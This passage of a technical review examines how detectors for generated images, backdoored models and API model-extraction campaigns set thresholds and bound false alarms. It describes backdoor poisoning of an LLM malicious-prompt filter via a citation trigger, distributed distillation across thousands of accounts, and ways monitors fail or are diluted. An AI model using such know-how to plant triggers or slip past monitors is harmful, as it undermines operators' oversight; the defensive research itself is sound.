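| 30% | 10% | 59% (63%) | 0 | 0.5% | 0 |
| 30% | 20% | 83% (59%) | 0 | 43.6% | 48.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 17% (70%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
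| 50% | 10% | 27% (58%) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 20% | 45% (54%) | 0 | 2.6% | 4.3% |

The uncorrected rule exceeded a 5% error budget in 49% to 73% of trials. The Hoeffding bound certified nothing in eight of the nine settings. The exception was the easiest setting, where accepting every image would meet the budget. In two settings where the filter accepted no images under the Hoeffding bound, it accepted about half of them under the Clopper–Pearson bound.

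The three certified rules never exceeded the error budget in 2,700 runs, but in 15 of the 27 combinations of rule and setting the filter accepted nothing and so could not make an error, which weakens this evidence. The result also suggests that the rules are conservative, since the guarantee allows failures in up to 10% of runs.

### Real images and machine sounds

For image forensics, Zhou and Wang used 800 genuine photographs and 100 images from each of seven generators, all from the GenImage benchmark. Their detector had an AUC of 0.835, meaning a random fake scores higher than a random genuine image 83.5% of the time. They randomly split the images into calibration and test halves 50 times. Each calibration set had about 750 images, far more than in the synthetic trials.

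Clopper–Pearson certified nothing at a 10% error budget. It accepted 10.3% of images at a 20% budget and 72% at a 40% budget. The result at 40% has little practical value, because fakes made up 47% of the data, so accepting every image would have given an error rate of only 47%. At the 20% budget, the uncorrected rule accepted 47% of images but exceeded that budget in 44% of the splits.

The second task was to detect faults from recordings of seven types of machine, such as fans and valves. Here an error is a faulty machine that the filter accepts as normal. Half the recordings were of faulty machines, and the AUC was between 0.60 and 0.65 for all four scoring methods. At budgets up to 20%, every certified rule abstained almost everywhere, because even the least suspicious recordings included too many faults. The uncorrected rule still accepted some recordings and exceeded the budget in 20%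 to 68% of splits.

Zhou and Wang deliberately used simple detectors and note that better ones would allow more coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv had a better model and more data, using about 5,000 images to calibrate a filter for a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. At a 1% error budget and δ = 0.1%, their filter accepted 79% of test images with an error rate of 0.92%.

### Generators missing from the calibration set

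A random split puts every generator in both halves, but a deployed filter will receive images from generators that did not exist when the operator calibrated it. Those images are not exchangeable with the calibration images. To isolate this effect, Zhou and Wang created six synthetic groups that differed in their share of fakes and in how well the scores separated fakes from genuine images. They compared trials in which all six groups appeared in both the calibration and test data with trials that calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three. The table gives the share of 100 trials that exceeded the budget. Its last column gives the results for a repair that sets a separate threshold for each calibration group and uses the strictest.

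| Rule and budget | All groups in both sets | Unseen groups | Unseen groups, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Clopper–Pearson, 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| Clopper–Pearson, 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |
| Betting, 10% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Betting, 20% | 1% | 29% | 3% |
| Uncorrected, 10% | 49% | 49% | 22% |

Across all budgets, Clopper–Pearson and betting exceeded the budget in 9% to 30% of trials with unseen groups. The rates at a 5% budget are compatible with the 10% the guarantee allows, but the rates at larger budgets are clearly higher. The bounds still held for the groups in the calibration set. At a 10% budget, the tighter Clopper–Pearson bound failed more often than betting because it accepted more images (62% versus 53%), which left less margin for a harder group. More calibration data from the same groups would reduce that margin further.

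The effect was smaller on real images. When Zhou and Wang calibrated on four generators and tested on the other three, Clopper–Pearson exceeded the budget in 2% of splits at α = 10% and 6% at α = 20%, both within the allowance. For machine sounds at a 40% budget, the rate of exceeding it was 18% to 26% for three of the four scoring methods. They caution that two tasks cannot represent every deployment.

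The failure rate for images depends sharply on which generators are new. The detector's AUC ranged from 0.98 for GLIDE to 0.69 for VQDM. Clopper–Pearson never exceeded the 20% budget when the test set contained at most one of the three hardest generators (VQDM, ADM and Stable Diffusion 1.5). It exceeded the budget in 21% of the runs with two of them and in every run with all three, though the latter result probably rests on only a handful of runs, because only one of the 35 ways to hold out three generators includes all three. Weighting these rates by how often each case arises gives an overall failure rate of about 10%, but an operator faces one particular set of new generators, for which failure may be almost certain.

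A pooled certificate averages over the calibration mix, so it can fail when the mix changes. Suppose half the accepted images come from a source where 2% of them are fake, and half from a source where 28% are. The pooled rate is 15%, within a 20% budget, but it rises to 28% if all later images come from the second source. In the sound data, the high-error source was a single machine type, valves. Clopper–Pearson exceeded the 40% budget in 63% of the runs that tested on unseen valves and in none of the others.

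GenImage covers early generators, and newer ones are harder to detect. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 published detectors on 26 generators from 2025 and 2026, using equal numbers of real and generated images. Most detectors performed near chance. SAFE labelled 99.8% of real images correctly but also labelled 99.8% of the fakes real. A filter that accepted every image SAFE labelled real would have a selective risk of 50% on this data, regardless of the risk level certified on an older calibration set. Choosing a new threshold would help little, because most detectors ranked fakes only slightly above real images, if at all. Retraining on images from the same 26 generators raised the accuracy of the best existing detectors to 87%.

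### Why the repair costs so much coverage

The repair divides δ among the calibration groups, computes a threshold for each and applies the strictest one to every image. This removed most of the overruns in the synthetic trials and all the observed Clopper–Pearson and betting overruns on images. But it cut Clopper–Pearson's coverage from 62% to 2% in the synthetic trials at a 10% budget, and coverage on images at a 40% budget fell from 70% to 3%.

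Part of the loss comes from smaller samples. Each synthetic group had 200 calibration points, and three groups shared δ, so δ′ fell to 0.1/600. At that δ′, a 10% budget requires a clean run of 83 points in every group, and a 20% budget requires 39. An easy group often has such a run, but the hardest group rarely does, and its threshold applies to all the others.

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how much data is needed to certify groups separately. Their example has a 10% error budget, a true error rate of 5% and an overall failure probability of 5%. For an 80% chance of certifying a group, one group alone needs 179 accepted calibration examples, while 50 groups need 450 each. If the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407. An error rate close to the budget therefore increases the data needed far more than a large number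 of groups does. Priye and colleagues reduce the data needed by merging groups, but a low error rate in one group can then again mask a high error rate in another.

Zhou and Wang describe their repair as a heuristic with no guarantee for unseen groups, since a new generator may be harder than any in the calibration set. A guarantee requires an assumption about how new groups arise. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) assumes that the groups themselves are exchangeable. Its method gives each of K calibration groups a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among the group's members, and assigns the remaining 1/(K + 1) to an infinitely extreme score.

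Applied to fakes grouped by generator, this would limit the chance that the filter misses a fake from a new generator, but it would not limit selective risk. As with DiFR's four honest set-ups, the number of groups determines the lowest usable limit, which would be 20% with four generators and 3.7% with the 26 in *AIGI-26*. The limit is an average over generators, so the filter could still miss most fakes from one of them.

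Exchangeability is doubtful here because developers build new generators to produce more convincing images than old ones. An operator who has collected some images from a new generator can use them as well. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the method to this case, but the guarantee is still marginal.

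## Deciding whether a trained model has a backdoor

A company that downloads an image classifier or a fine-tuned language model may want to know whether someone has planted a backdoor in it. A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's chosen output when the input contains a trigger, such as a faint pattern of pixels or an odd phrase. Accuracy tests miss backdoors because ordinary test data do not contain the trigger.

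A model-level backdoor detector gives each model one score, so each calibration point is a trained model. Running a thousand more images through one clean model measures its score more precisely but adds no calibration points. A hundred clean models is a large calibration set in this field, and some detectors have used four or fewer.

### Local dominant probability

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents a certified backdoor detector for image classifiers. Attackers usually want a trigger to be faint, so that people do not notice it, and to survive noise, so that it works on blurred or compressed images. The detector exploits these two properties. If a trigger has both, every clean image lies close to a region that the model assigns to the attacker's target class, and random noise will often push the image into that region.

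The detector's statistic, the local dominant probability, measures this effect. The detector takes one image from each of the K classes and makes 1,024 noisy copies of it, using Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For each image, it records the share of copies that the model assigns to each class. It then averages each class's share over the K images, and the largest average is the statistic.

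Suppose a benign model has four classes and is tested on one image from each. Noisy copies of each image stay in the right class 85% of the time and otherwise spread evenly over the other three. Every class then has an average share of 25%, the lowest value the statistic can take. Suppose instead that a backdoor targets class 4. Noise sends 40% of the copies of the other three images into class 4, while all copies of the class 4 image stay there. The average share of class 4 is then (3 × 0.4 + 1)/4, or 55%.

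### Shadow models and discarded scores

To set a threshold, the defender needs scores from benign models. Xiang and colleagues assume that the defender has no accurate clean model for the same task, since such a model would make the suspicious one unnecessary. The defender instead uses a small set of clean images to train N shadow models with the same architecture as the suspicious model. In the main experiments, this set contained 5,000 images, or 10,000 for the largest task.

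Shadow models learn from little data, so their scores vary widely and a few are very high. These high scores raise the threshold and cause missed attacks. The defender can therefore treat the m highest scores as outliers. Let c be the number of shadow scores below the suspect's score, or N − m if that is smaller. The adjusted p-value is

q = 1 − (1 + c)/(N − m + 1) = (N − m − c)/(N − m + 1),

and the detector raises an alarm if q ≤ α.

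The numerator on the right counts the remaining shadow scores that are at least as high as the suspect's. Unlike the conformal p-value, it does not add 1 to this count, so q is zero when the suspect outscores every shadow model. With ten shadow models and no discards, a conformal detector set to 5% could never raise an alarm, but CBD raises one whenever the suspect has the highest of the 11 scores.

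### When detection is certain

"Certified" means that the detector is guaranteed to catch an attack that meets a certain condition. Let Δ be the trigger's largest size over the K images, where size is the Euclidean distance between an image with the trigger and the same image without it. Let π be the trigger's robustness, the lowest probability over the same images that the model assigns a triggered image with added noise to the target class. Let S be the shadow score used as the threshold.

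Moving the centre of the noise from the triggered image back to the clean one can lower the target-class probability, but only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ) at worst, where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. The suspect's score is at least this large, so the detector is certain to raise an alarm if

Δ < σ (Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(S)).

With σ = 1 and S = 0.5, for example, the certificate covers triggers of size up to 1.28 if their robustness is 90%, but only up to 0.52 if it is 70%. Discarding high shadow scores lowers S, which extends the certificate to more attacks.

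Checking the condition requires the trigger, which the defender does not have. The certificate therefore describes a class of attacks that cannot escape detection, but the defender cannot use it to confirm that a model that passed is clean. It also does not cover triggers that noise easily destroys. Xiang and colleagues give the example of WaNet, an attack that slightly warps each image. CBD cannot detect WaNet, but adding noise to the inputs and taking a majority vote quickly reduces the attack's success rate.

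### Two bounds on false alarms

The certificate needs a bound on false alarms, because a detector that always raised an alarm would certify every attack as detectable. Xiang and colleagues prove one bound for finite N and another as N approaches infinity. Both assume that shadow models tend to score at least as high as real benign models.

Let Z be the false-alarm rate of the detector built from one particular set of shadow models. For every N, Z is stochastically dominated by a random variable B with distribution

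Beta(m + l + 1, N − m − l), where l = ⌊α(N − m + 1)⌋.

Z is no more likely than B to exceed any given rate. B follows the usual Beta distribution for a rank threshold with m + l shadow scores above it, and its mean is (m + l + 1)/(N + 1).

The asymptotic result is that, as N grows with m/N fixed, the probability that Z exceeds

α + (1 − α)m/N

by any fixed margin goes to zero. The formula has a simple explanation. A share m/N of the shadow scores lies above the cut because the defender discarded them, and a further share α of the rest lies above the threshold.

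The table gives the average of B at α = 5%, with its 95th percentile in brackets. With 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate of the detector being used is at most the bracketed value. If shadow and benign models have the same continuous score distribution, the figures in the table are the actual false-alarm rates.

| Shadow models N | No scores discarded | Highest fifth discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% (26%) | 27.3% (51%) |
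| 25 | 7.7% (18%) | 26.9% (42%) |
| 50 | 5.9% (12%) | 25.5% (36%) |
| 100 | 5.9% (10%) | 24.8% (32%) |
| Limit | 5% | 24% |

Training more shadow models reduces the excess false-positive rate caused by small samples, but not the increase caused by discarding scores. With no discards, the average rate is 4.1 percentage points above its limit with ten shadow models and 0.9 points above it with 100. Discarding the highest fifth of the scores adds 18 points with ten models and 19 points with 100. Lowering α does not remove this increase either, because the limit can never fall below m/N, the fraction of scores discarded. An operator who discards a fifth of the scores therefore has no guarantee below 20% at any α.

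Restoring the missing 1 would lower the average only from 25/101 to 24/101 for 100 shadow models with 20 discards.

To choose m, Xiang and colleagues suggest a rule that counts a score as an outlier if it is far above the median relative to the typical spread. On their four data sets, the rule discards between 1% and 16% of scores. It discards about 5% even when the scores are perfectly Gaussian, because of where the cut-off is set, and this raises the limit from 5% to 9.75%. The Beta bound also treats m as fixed in advance, but the rule picks m from the same scores that set the threshold.

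### What the experiments can establish

In one experiment, Xiang and colleagues planted three kinds of trigger: a small patch, a faint chessboard pattern and a noise pattern blended into the whole image. They trained 20 models for each trigger on each of the data sets GTSRB (German traffic signs), SVHN and CIFAR-10. The table gives false-alarm rates and average detection rates with 100 shadow models at α = 5%.

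| Data set | False alarms, m = 0 | Detection, m = 0 | False alarms, m = 20 | Detection, m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 0% | 83% | 0% | 93% |
| SVHN | 0% | 85% | 0% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 65% | 25% | 78% |

The paper does not report how many benign models this experiment used. It cannot have been 50, the number used in another experiment, because 25% of 50 is not a whole number. All the reported rates are multiples of 5%, which suggests 20 models, the same as the number of backdoored models per trigger. If there were 20, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the false-alarm rate is 0% to 16.8% for no alarms and 8.7% to 49.1% for five. The observed rates of zero are therefore compatible with true rates three times the nominal 5%, while the CIFAR-10 rate is clearly above 5%.

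Xiang and colleagues repeated the test with 10, 25 and 50 shadow models, discarding a fifth of the scores each time. At every size, the false-alarm rates were 0%, 0% and 25%, and average detection was between 88% and 90%. They conclude that the method works well with few shadow models. This is weak evidence about false alarms, because each size appears to have had only one calibration set per data set, and the Beta law predicts that small sets mainly increase the variation between sets. Measuring that variation would require repeating the experiment with many sets of ten shadow models.

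A separate experiment covered more benign models. It used 50 per data set and 50 attacks with random triggers of size at most 0.75. At the settings with the highest certified detection, the results were:

| Data set | Detected | Certain to be detected | False alarms | 95% interval for false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 100% | 98% | 0 of 50 | 0–7.1% |
| SVHN | 100% | 84% | 0 of 50 | 0–7.1% |
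| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 3 of 50 | 1.3–16.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% | 5 of 50 | 3.3–21.8% |

These are the best results over a range of noise levels and discard rates, so a defender who must choose these settings without seeing any attacks may do worse.

The local dominant probability separates backdoored models from benign ones well, but it is hard to find the right threshold without benign models. When Xiang and colleagues used benign models to set the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, they detected 89% of the attacks in the first experiment, as many as with the version that discarded 20 shadow scores.

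### Do shadow models score higher than real ones?

Both bounds depend on the assumption that shadow models tend to score at least as high as real benign ones. The reasoning is that shadow models are trained on little data and so have less accurate decision boundaries, which makes it easier for noise to push images into the wrong class. Xiang and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes, showing that moving the boundary further from its best position in one direction raises the expected score. In their plots, the shadow models tend to score higher than the benign ones on all four data sets.

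A simple calculation illustrates how much depends on the size of the difference. Suppose both groups have Gaussian scores with the same spread, and the defender has unlimited shadow models:

| Real benign models, compared with shadow models | False alarms, no discards | False alarms, highest fifth discarded |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation lower | 0.4% | 4.4% |
| Same average | 5% | 24% |
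| One standard deviation higher | 26% | 62% |

Discarding a fifth of the scores gives about the intended rate if real models score one standard deviation lower, but nearly five times that rate if there is no difference.

The measured false-alarm rates are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, 25% of benign models triggered alarms, about the average that the Beta bound allows, so shadow and benign models may have scored similarly. On GTSRB and SVHN, there were no alarms among 20 models, which would happen only 0.3% of the time if the true rate were 25%, so benign models probably did score lower than shadow models. When Xiang and colleagues trained the shadow models on only 100 images per class, they discarded 40 of 100 scores and still saw false-alarm rates of 0%, 0% and 5%, although the bound then averages 44%. The right number to discard therefore depends on how poorly the shadow models are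 trained compared with the suspect model.

A defender cannot measure that difference, because doing so requires accurate benign models, which the method assumes are unavailable. Xiang and colleagues tested whether unbalanced training data raise the score by training 20 benign SVHN models on balanced data and 20 with extra images of one class. The average scores were 0.445 and 0.429, respectively, with no significant difference. However, because the groups were small, the 95% interval for the effect of imbalance runs from a decrease of about 0.09 to an increase of about 0.06, which is half a standard deviation.

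Another experiment tested the Beta bound with 300 shadow models for GTSRB, drawing some for calibration and measuring false alarms on the rest. The bound held for every calibration size and discard rate tested. Because both groups were shadow models, the result confirms the calculation but provides no evidence about how shadow models differ from real ones.

All the shadow models train on subsets of one small clean set, so an unusual set can shift all their scores together. Training more shadow models on the same images does not correct this error. In the experiment with three triggers, Xiang and colleagues also used the shadow models to choose the noise level σ, which the proof treats as fixed. Tuning one number probably has little effect with 100 shadow models, but could have more with ten.

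### The cost of more models

Training and scoring one shadow model on an older consumer graphics card took 38 seconds for a CIFAR-10 classifier and about 42 minutes for a TinyImageNet one. If the shadow models were independent and scored like real benign ones, setting the threshold at the highest of 59 scores would keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5% with 95% confidence. Training and scoring 59 models would take under two days for TinyImageNet. A 1% rate would need 299 models, or about nine days.

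A defender can reuse a set of shadow models to test later models with the same task and architecture, but needs a new set if either changes. To cover an online repository with 500 combinations of task and architecture, a defender would have to train 50,000 shadow models, at 100 per combination.

### Searching the training data instead

A defender who has the training data can look for poisoned examples before training the final model. Each calibration example is then a single image, so a set of 1,000 is practical. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a preliminary model on the suspicious data and makes three noisy copies of each image. It measures the largest change in any class probability for each copy, then averages the three values to get a score called the randomized probability perturbation. Triggers tend to keep a prediction stable, so the detector flags images with unusually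 low scores.

The threshold is the k-th lowest score among n clean calibration images, where k is α(n + 1) rounded up. Lin and colleagues bound the false-alarm rate by

α + 1/(n + 1).

With n = 100 and α = 5%, the bound is 5.99% and the average rate is 6/101, or 5.94%. CBD with 100 shadow models and no discards has the same average rate, because both rules omit the added 1.

The theorem states the bound for a given calibration set, but its proof counts ranks, which bounds only the average false-alarm rate over calibration sets. The proof also cites the Beta law, under which the rate is above 5.99% for about 44% of calibration sets and above 10% for about one in 17. A companion theorem's 4.0% bound on the average rate is also incorrect, because its proof miscounts the ranks by one.

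Some measured rates exceeded the bound by far more than this error can explain. On four image data sets, with n = 100 and α = 5%, the rates ranged from 1.2% to 31.2%. Under the Beta law, a calibration set of this size gives a rate above 20% only about once in 50,000 draws. Many of the training sets were deliberately unbalanced, with some classes up to 200 times as large as others, so the calibration images may have had a different mix of classes from the training data. When Lin and colleagues gave the calibration images the same imbalance as the training data, the range narrowed to between 1.7% and 13.7%.

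Some excess remained, even though the published rates are averages over several runs. One possible reason is that the preliminary model was trained on the images being inspected but not on the calibration images. Models often make more stable predictions on examples they were trained on, which would make clean training images look poisoned.

The false-alarm rate has different practical consequences here than for whole models. In a training set of 50,000 images with 150 poisoned ones, filtering at a false-alarm rate of 5.94% removes about 3,000 clean images, and at least 95% of the flagged images are clean. Losing 6% of the clean images may do little harm if they are spread evenly across classes, but Lin and colleagues warn that unrepresentative calibration data could concentrate false alarms in rare classes.

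### Four clean adapters

Many people customise language models with LoRA adapters, small files of weight changes added to a base model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studied adapters that turn a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model into a filter for malicious prompts. Adding 25 poisoned examples to a training set of 546 was enough to make the filter pass any malicious prompt that began with a certain citation.

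Without running the model, one of Lelle's detectors measures the size of the update in each of 196 weight matrices and takes the standard deviation of these sizes. The four clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴), and the 30 poisoned ones between 1.062 and 1.119. Lelle set the threshold at the highest clean score, which caught every poisoned adapter with no false alarms.

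The perfect separation of poisoned and clean adapters is unlikely to be a coincidence. If scores were unrelated to poisoning and the adapters were exchangeable, the chance that any of the 19 statistics Lelle tried would separate the groups perfectly would be below 0.1%. The threshold's false-alarm rate is much less certain because the threshold was set using only four clean adapters. A fifth exchangeable clean adapter would have the highest score one time in five, so the expected false-alarm rate is 20%. For this particular threshold, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is 53%. The absence of false alarms among the four adapters adds no information because they were used to set the threshold. Lelle notes that the result describes these four adapters and not clean adapters in general.

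The threshold calibrated for rank-16 adapters did not work when the rank, which determines how many parameters an adapter has, changed. It flagged every clean adapter at rank 32 and missed every poisoned one at rank 8. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and calibrate a separate threshold for each rank.

The statistic itself failed on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Clean and poisoned scores overlapped almost completely, and the random seed used in training affected the score more than poisoning did. Lelle had 19 poisoned adapters at this size but trained them with only three seeds, so they provide less independent evidence than 19 adapters with different seeds would.

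Lelle's other detector puts various phrases in front of malicious prompts and checks whether any phrase makes the filter pass unusually many of them. The threshold from the smaller Qwen model also separated clean from poisoned adapters on the larger Qwen model and on a Llama model. Each of these tests included only one clean adapter, so they provide considerable evidence about detection but almost none about false alarms.

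### Clean models with a different learning rate

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares a fine-tuned language model's weights with those of a trusted reference model. The detector measures how strongly the weight difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, and words from the trigger tend to stand out. Comparing five clean models in pairs gives the normal mean and standard deviation of this measure for each token. The ten pairs share models, so they contain less information than ten independent comparisons.

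The detector raises an alarm if a model's highest standardised score in the scanned layers exceeds the highest score of any clean model held out for calibration. This threshold caught every backdoor and at first seemed to cause no false alarms. Then Khilar tested clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and two scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. A lower learning rate changes the weights less, so the difference from the reference model no longer resembles the differences among the five clean models.

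Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size removed the false alarms on two of six clean models without losing any detections. But zero false alarms in six models is weak evidence, and the rescaling was meant to fix a problem found on these same models. On a Qwen model, the threshold is based on the score of a single held-out clean model. If clean models are exchangeable, the next one will exceed that score half the time.

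The files a user downloads include an adapter's rank but often not the learning rate used to train it. An auditor could calibrate on models trained with many different recipes, but testing at the 5% level would then require at least 19 recipes, all exchangeable with the suspect model's recipe.

Khilar's method also identifies a suspicious token, which gives an auditor another way to check a doubtful alarm. The top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two model families. The auditor can run the model in isolation on phrases containing the token and see whether its behaviour changes. If it does, the alarm no longer depends on a threshold set from a handful of clean models. Unchanged behaviour doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the auditor may not have found the full trigger.

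## Spotting model extraction in API traffic

Model extraction means copying a model by sending it many queries and training a second model on the answers. An attacker can do this through one ordinary account or spread the queries across several thousand. To detect extraction, a provider compares the mix of incoming queries with past benign traffic, but it can easily overestimate how many independent benign examples that traffic contains. For example, a provider might have a million queries from the past 24 weeks, but these give it only 24 separate weekly mixes to compare against.

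### Campaigns disclosed in 2026

Distillation is the training of one model on another's outputs. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but competitors can also distil them without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three such campaigns, which the company attributes to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The campaigns made more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction queries with unrelated customer requests.

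In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation campaigns by companies based in China. According to MeriTalk, the advisory names six companies and dates the activity back to at least late 2024. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites two campaigns from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which came out the same month as the advisory. One campaign made more than 151 million exchanges in three months through about 3,500 accounts, or several hundred per account per day. The other forwarded almost 300,000 requests from real customers in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day.

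A limit on queries per account would catch the first campaign but not the second. Anthropic traced the three earlier campaigns mainly through IP addresses, request metadata and similar evidence, which a careful attacker can hide. The queries themselves are harder to hide, but each one may look harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. It becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts.

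### PRADA and VarDetect

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes an early monitor for image classifiers that examines the distances between one client's queries. For each new image, the monitor records the distance to the nearest stored image that the classifier put in the same class. Distances between random points in a bounded space are nearly Gaussian, so Juuti and colleagues expected the distances for benign queries to be nearly Gaussian too. Attackers at the time often generated images by altering earlier ones in steps of fixed size, which makes many of the distances almost equal.

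Once a client has more than 100 recorded distances, PRADA removes outliers and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic

W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where the x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in increasing order and the constants aᵢ reflect where sorted Gaussian values should fall. W is close to 1 for Gaussian data, and PRADA raises an alarm when it drops below a threshold δ.

The null distribution of W is known for independent Gaussian values, but Juuti and colleagues chose δ by experiment. Setting δ to 0.96 gave no false alarms for a digit classifier, while a traffic-sign classifier needed 0.87. With 100 independent Gaussian distances, W would fall below 0.96 about 0.4% of the time and below 0.87 less than once in a million. Such a low δ suggests that benign distances between traffic-sign images are not Gaussian. Photographs taken from a car approaching a sign deviated even further, because successive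 images are so similar, and they caused many false alarms at δ = 0.94.

A fixed δ also does not give a fixed false-alarm rate. As a client sends more queries, W settles at a value that depends on the shape of that client's distances. If that value is above δ, the client eventually stops triggering alarms, and if it is below δ, an alarm becomes practically certain. Apart from the driving sequences, the evidence for a zero false-alarm rate came from 15 simulated benign clients per classifier, and the same clients had been used in choosing δ.

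*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) introduced VarDetect, which replaced the Gaussian assumption with a comparison between batches. VarDetect keeps each user's last 100 images, compresses them with a neural network, and measures their MMD from the classifier's training images. The provider sets the alarm threshold. In the experiments, a threshold of 0.25 was high enough to accept users who sent the kinds of image the classifier was trained on, but accepting users who sent similar images from other classes required 0.5.

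Pal and colleagues give no error rate for either threshold. VarDetect also repeats the test after every new query, so an active benign user has many chances to trigger a false alarm. If benign users' images change over time, Pal and colleagues suggest adding the wrongly flagged user's images to the training data and retraining the network. Retraining changes the scores, so the old threshold may no longer be appropriate.

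### Windows of 1,500 queries

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applies the MMD to language-model traffic. A sentence encoder turns each query into a vector, and the detector tests the vectors in windows of 1,500 queries. A window can contain queries from one account or many, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting the same queries among several accounts within a window.

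For each experiment, Liu and colleagues put 80% of the benign queries in a reference pool and kept 20% for evaluation. To set the threshold, they drew 1,000 pairs of 1,500-query batches from the reference pool, computed the MMD² for each pair, and took the 95th percentile. They then scored each incoming window by its average MMD² against 20 reference batches.

Across 14 combinations of attack and benign data, the detector flagged 0.3% of benign windows and every window that contained only attack queries. It caught 93.7% of windows in which 10% of the queries came from an attacker, and 59.0% when that share was 5%. On five of the combinations, reducing the window from 1,500 queries to 100 cut detection at a 5% attack share from 74.4% to 1.2%.

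PRADA worked poorly on the same text. In its original form, it raised alarms on 51.6% of benign streams and 49.0% of attack streams, so its alarms did not help distinguish attacks from benign traffic. The distances between text vectors evidently did not follow the pattern that PRADA relies on for benign images.

### Why so few false alarms?

A threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5% of benign windows. The paper does not explain why the measured rate was only 0.3%, but a likely reason is that the scores used to set the threshold are noisier than the scores compared with it. Each calibration score contains sampling noise from two batches, while the score of an incoming window is averaged over 20 reference batches, which removes most of the noise on the reference side.

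The kernel k(x, y) = xy from the image tests gives an idea of the effect, with each query reduced to one number. Let R and T be the means of a reference batch and a benign window, measured in standard errors from the true mean. For large independent batches, both are standard Gaussian variables. On this scale, the MMD² estimate for one pair is approximately

(R − T)² − 2,

and its 95th percentile is 5.68. Averaging over a very large number of reference batches replaces the estimate with T² − 1, which exceeds 5.68 only 1.0% of the time. With 20 batches, the rate is slightly higher, at about 1.1%.

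The reduction is greater when many features contribute. For each feature, the variance of a single-pair score is 8 on this scale. The variance of a score averaged over 20 references is

2 + 2/20 + 4/20 = 2.3.

The first term comes from the incoming window, the second from the reference batches, and the third from the comparison between them. With many equally weighted features, both scores are nearly Gaussian. A threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the mean of the single-pair scores is then 3.07 standard deviations above the mean of the averaged scores, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The measured rate of 0.3% lies between the two cases.

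An experiment in the paper supports this explanation. With one reference batch per incoming window, the false-alarm rate was 5.3%, close to the nominal 5%. With 5, 10 and 20 batches, it was 0.3%, 1.1% and 0.3%. Liu and colleagues describe the one-batch version as less stable, but it is the only one in which the two kinds of score match. The same calculation predicts a false-alarm rate between 0.8% and 4% for a threshold at the 90th percentile, and they measured 1.6%.

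The detector is therefore conservative on this data and misses some attacks that a matched threshold would catch. On the five combinations, lowering the threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile raised detection at a 5% attack share from 74.4% to 83.6%. A provider could correct the mismatch by scoring each benign calibration batch against 20 reference batches, as it does with incoming traffic.

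### A thousand comparisons from one pool

The 1,000 calibration scores all reuse the same queries, so they are not independent. Drawing 1,000 pairs of batches with no overlap, at 1,500 queries per batch, would take three million queries. A pool of 8,000, for example, has room for only five disjoint batches, and two random batches from it share about 281 queries on average. Drawing more pairs estimates more precisely how batches from that pool differ, but adds no information about benign traffic outside the pool. In the experiments, reducing the number of calibration scores from 1,000 to 100 made almost no difference.

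The evaluation windows and reference pools came from the same data sets, with each query assigned to one or the other. Benign windows therefore differed from the reference mainly because of random sampling. Real traffic also varies because different people use the service at different times, and one person's queries tend to resemble each other.

If each user sends m queries with a correlation of ρ between them, a window of n queries contains about as much information about the average query as

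n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose a window has 1,500 queries from 30 users, 50 from each, and ρ is 0.2. The effective sample size is then only 139. If the provider set the threshold by drawing individual queries from a large mixed pool, a test of one feature at the 5% level would flag about 55% of benign windows. Drawing whole users instead would preserve this dependence, as shuffling whole scenes does for video frames.

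### When attack queries enter the reference pool

A short formula gives the effect of contaminated reference data on the MMD. Suppose a share ε of the reference pool and a share ρ of the incoming window come from the same attack. Subtracting the two mixtures cancels everything they have in common and leaves

MMD² = (ρ − ε)² × MMD²(attack, benign).

The distance is therefore the same whether the window contains 5% attack queries and the reference pool is clean, or the reverse. If both contain 5%, the distance is zero.

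Liu and colleagues measured this by adding attack queries to the reference pool and recomputing the threshold. Their results follow the formula closely when arranged by the difference between the two shares:

| Difference in attack share | Share in reference pool → share in window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0%; 5% → 5%; 10% → 10% | 1.1%; 0.3%; 0.0% |
| 1 point | 1% → 0% | 1.1% |
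| 4 points | 1% → 5% | 31.0% |
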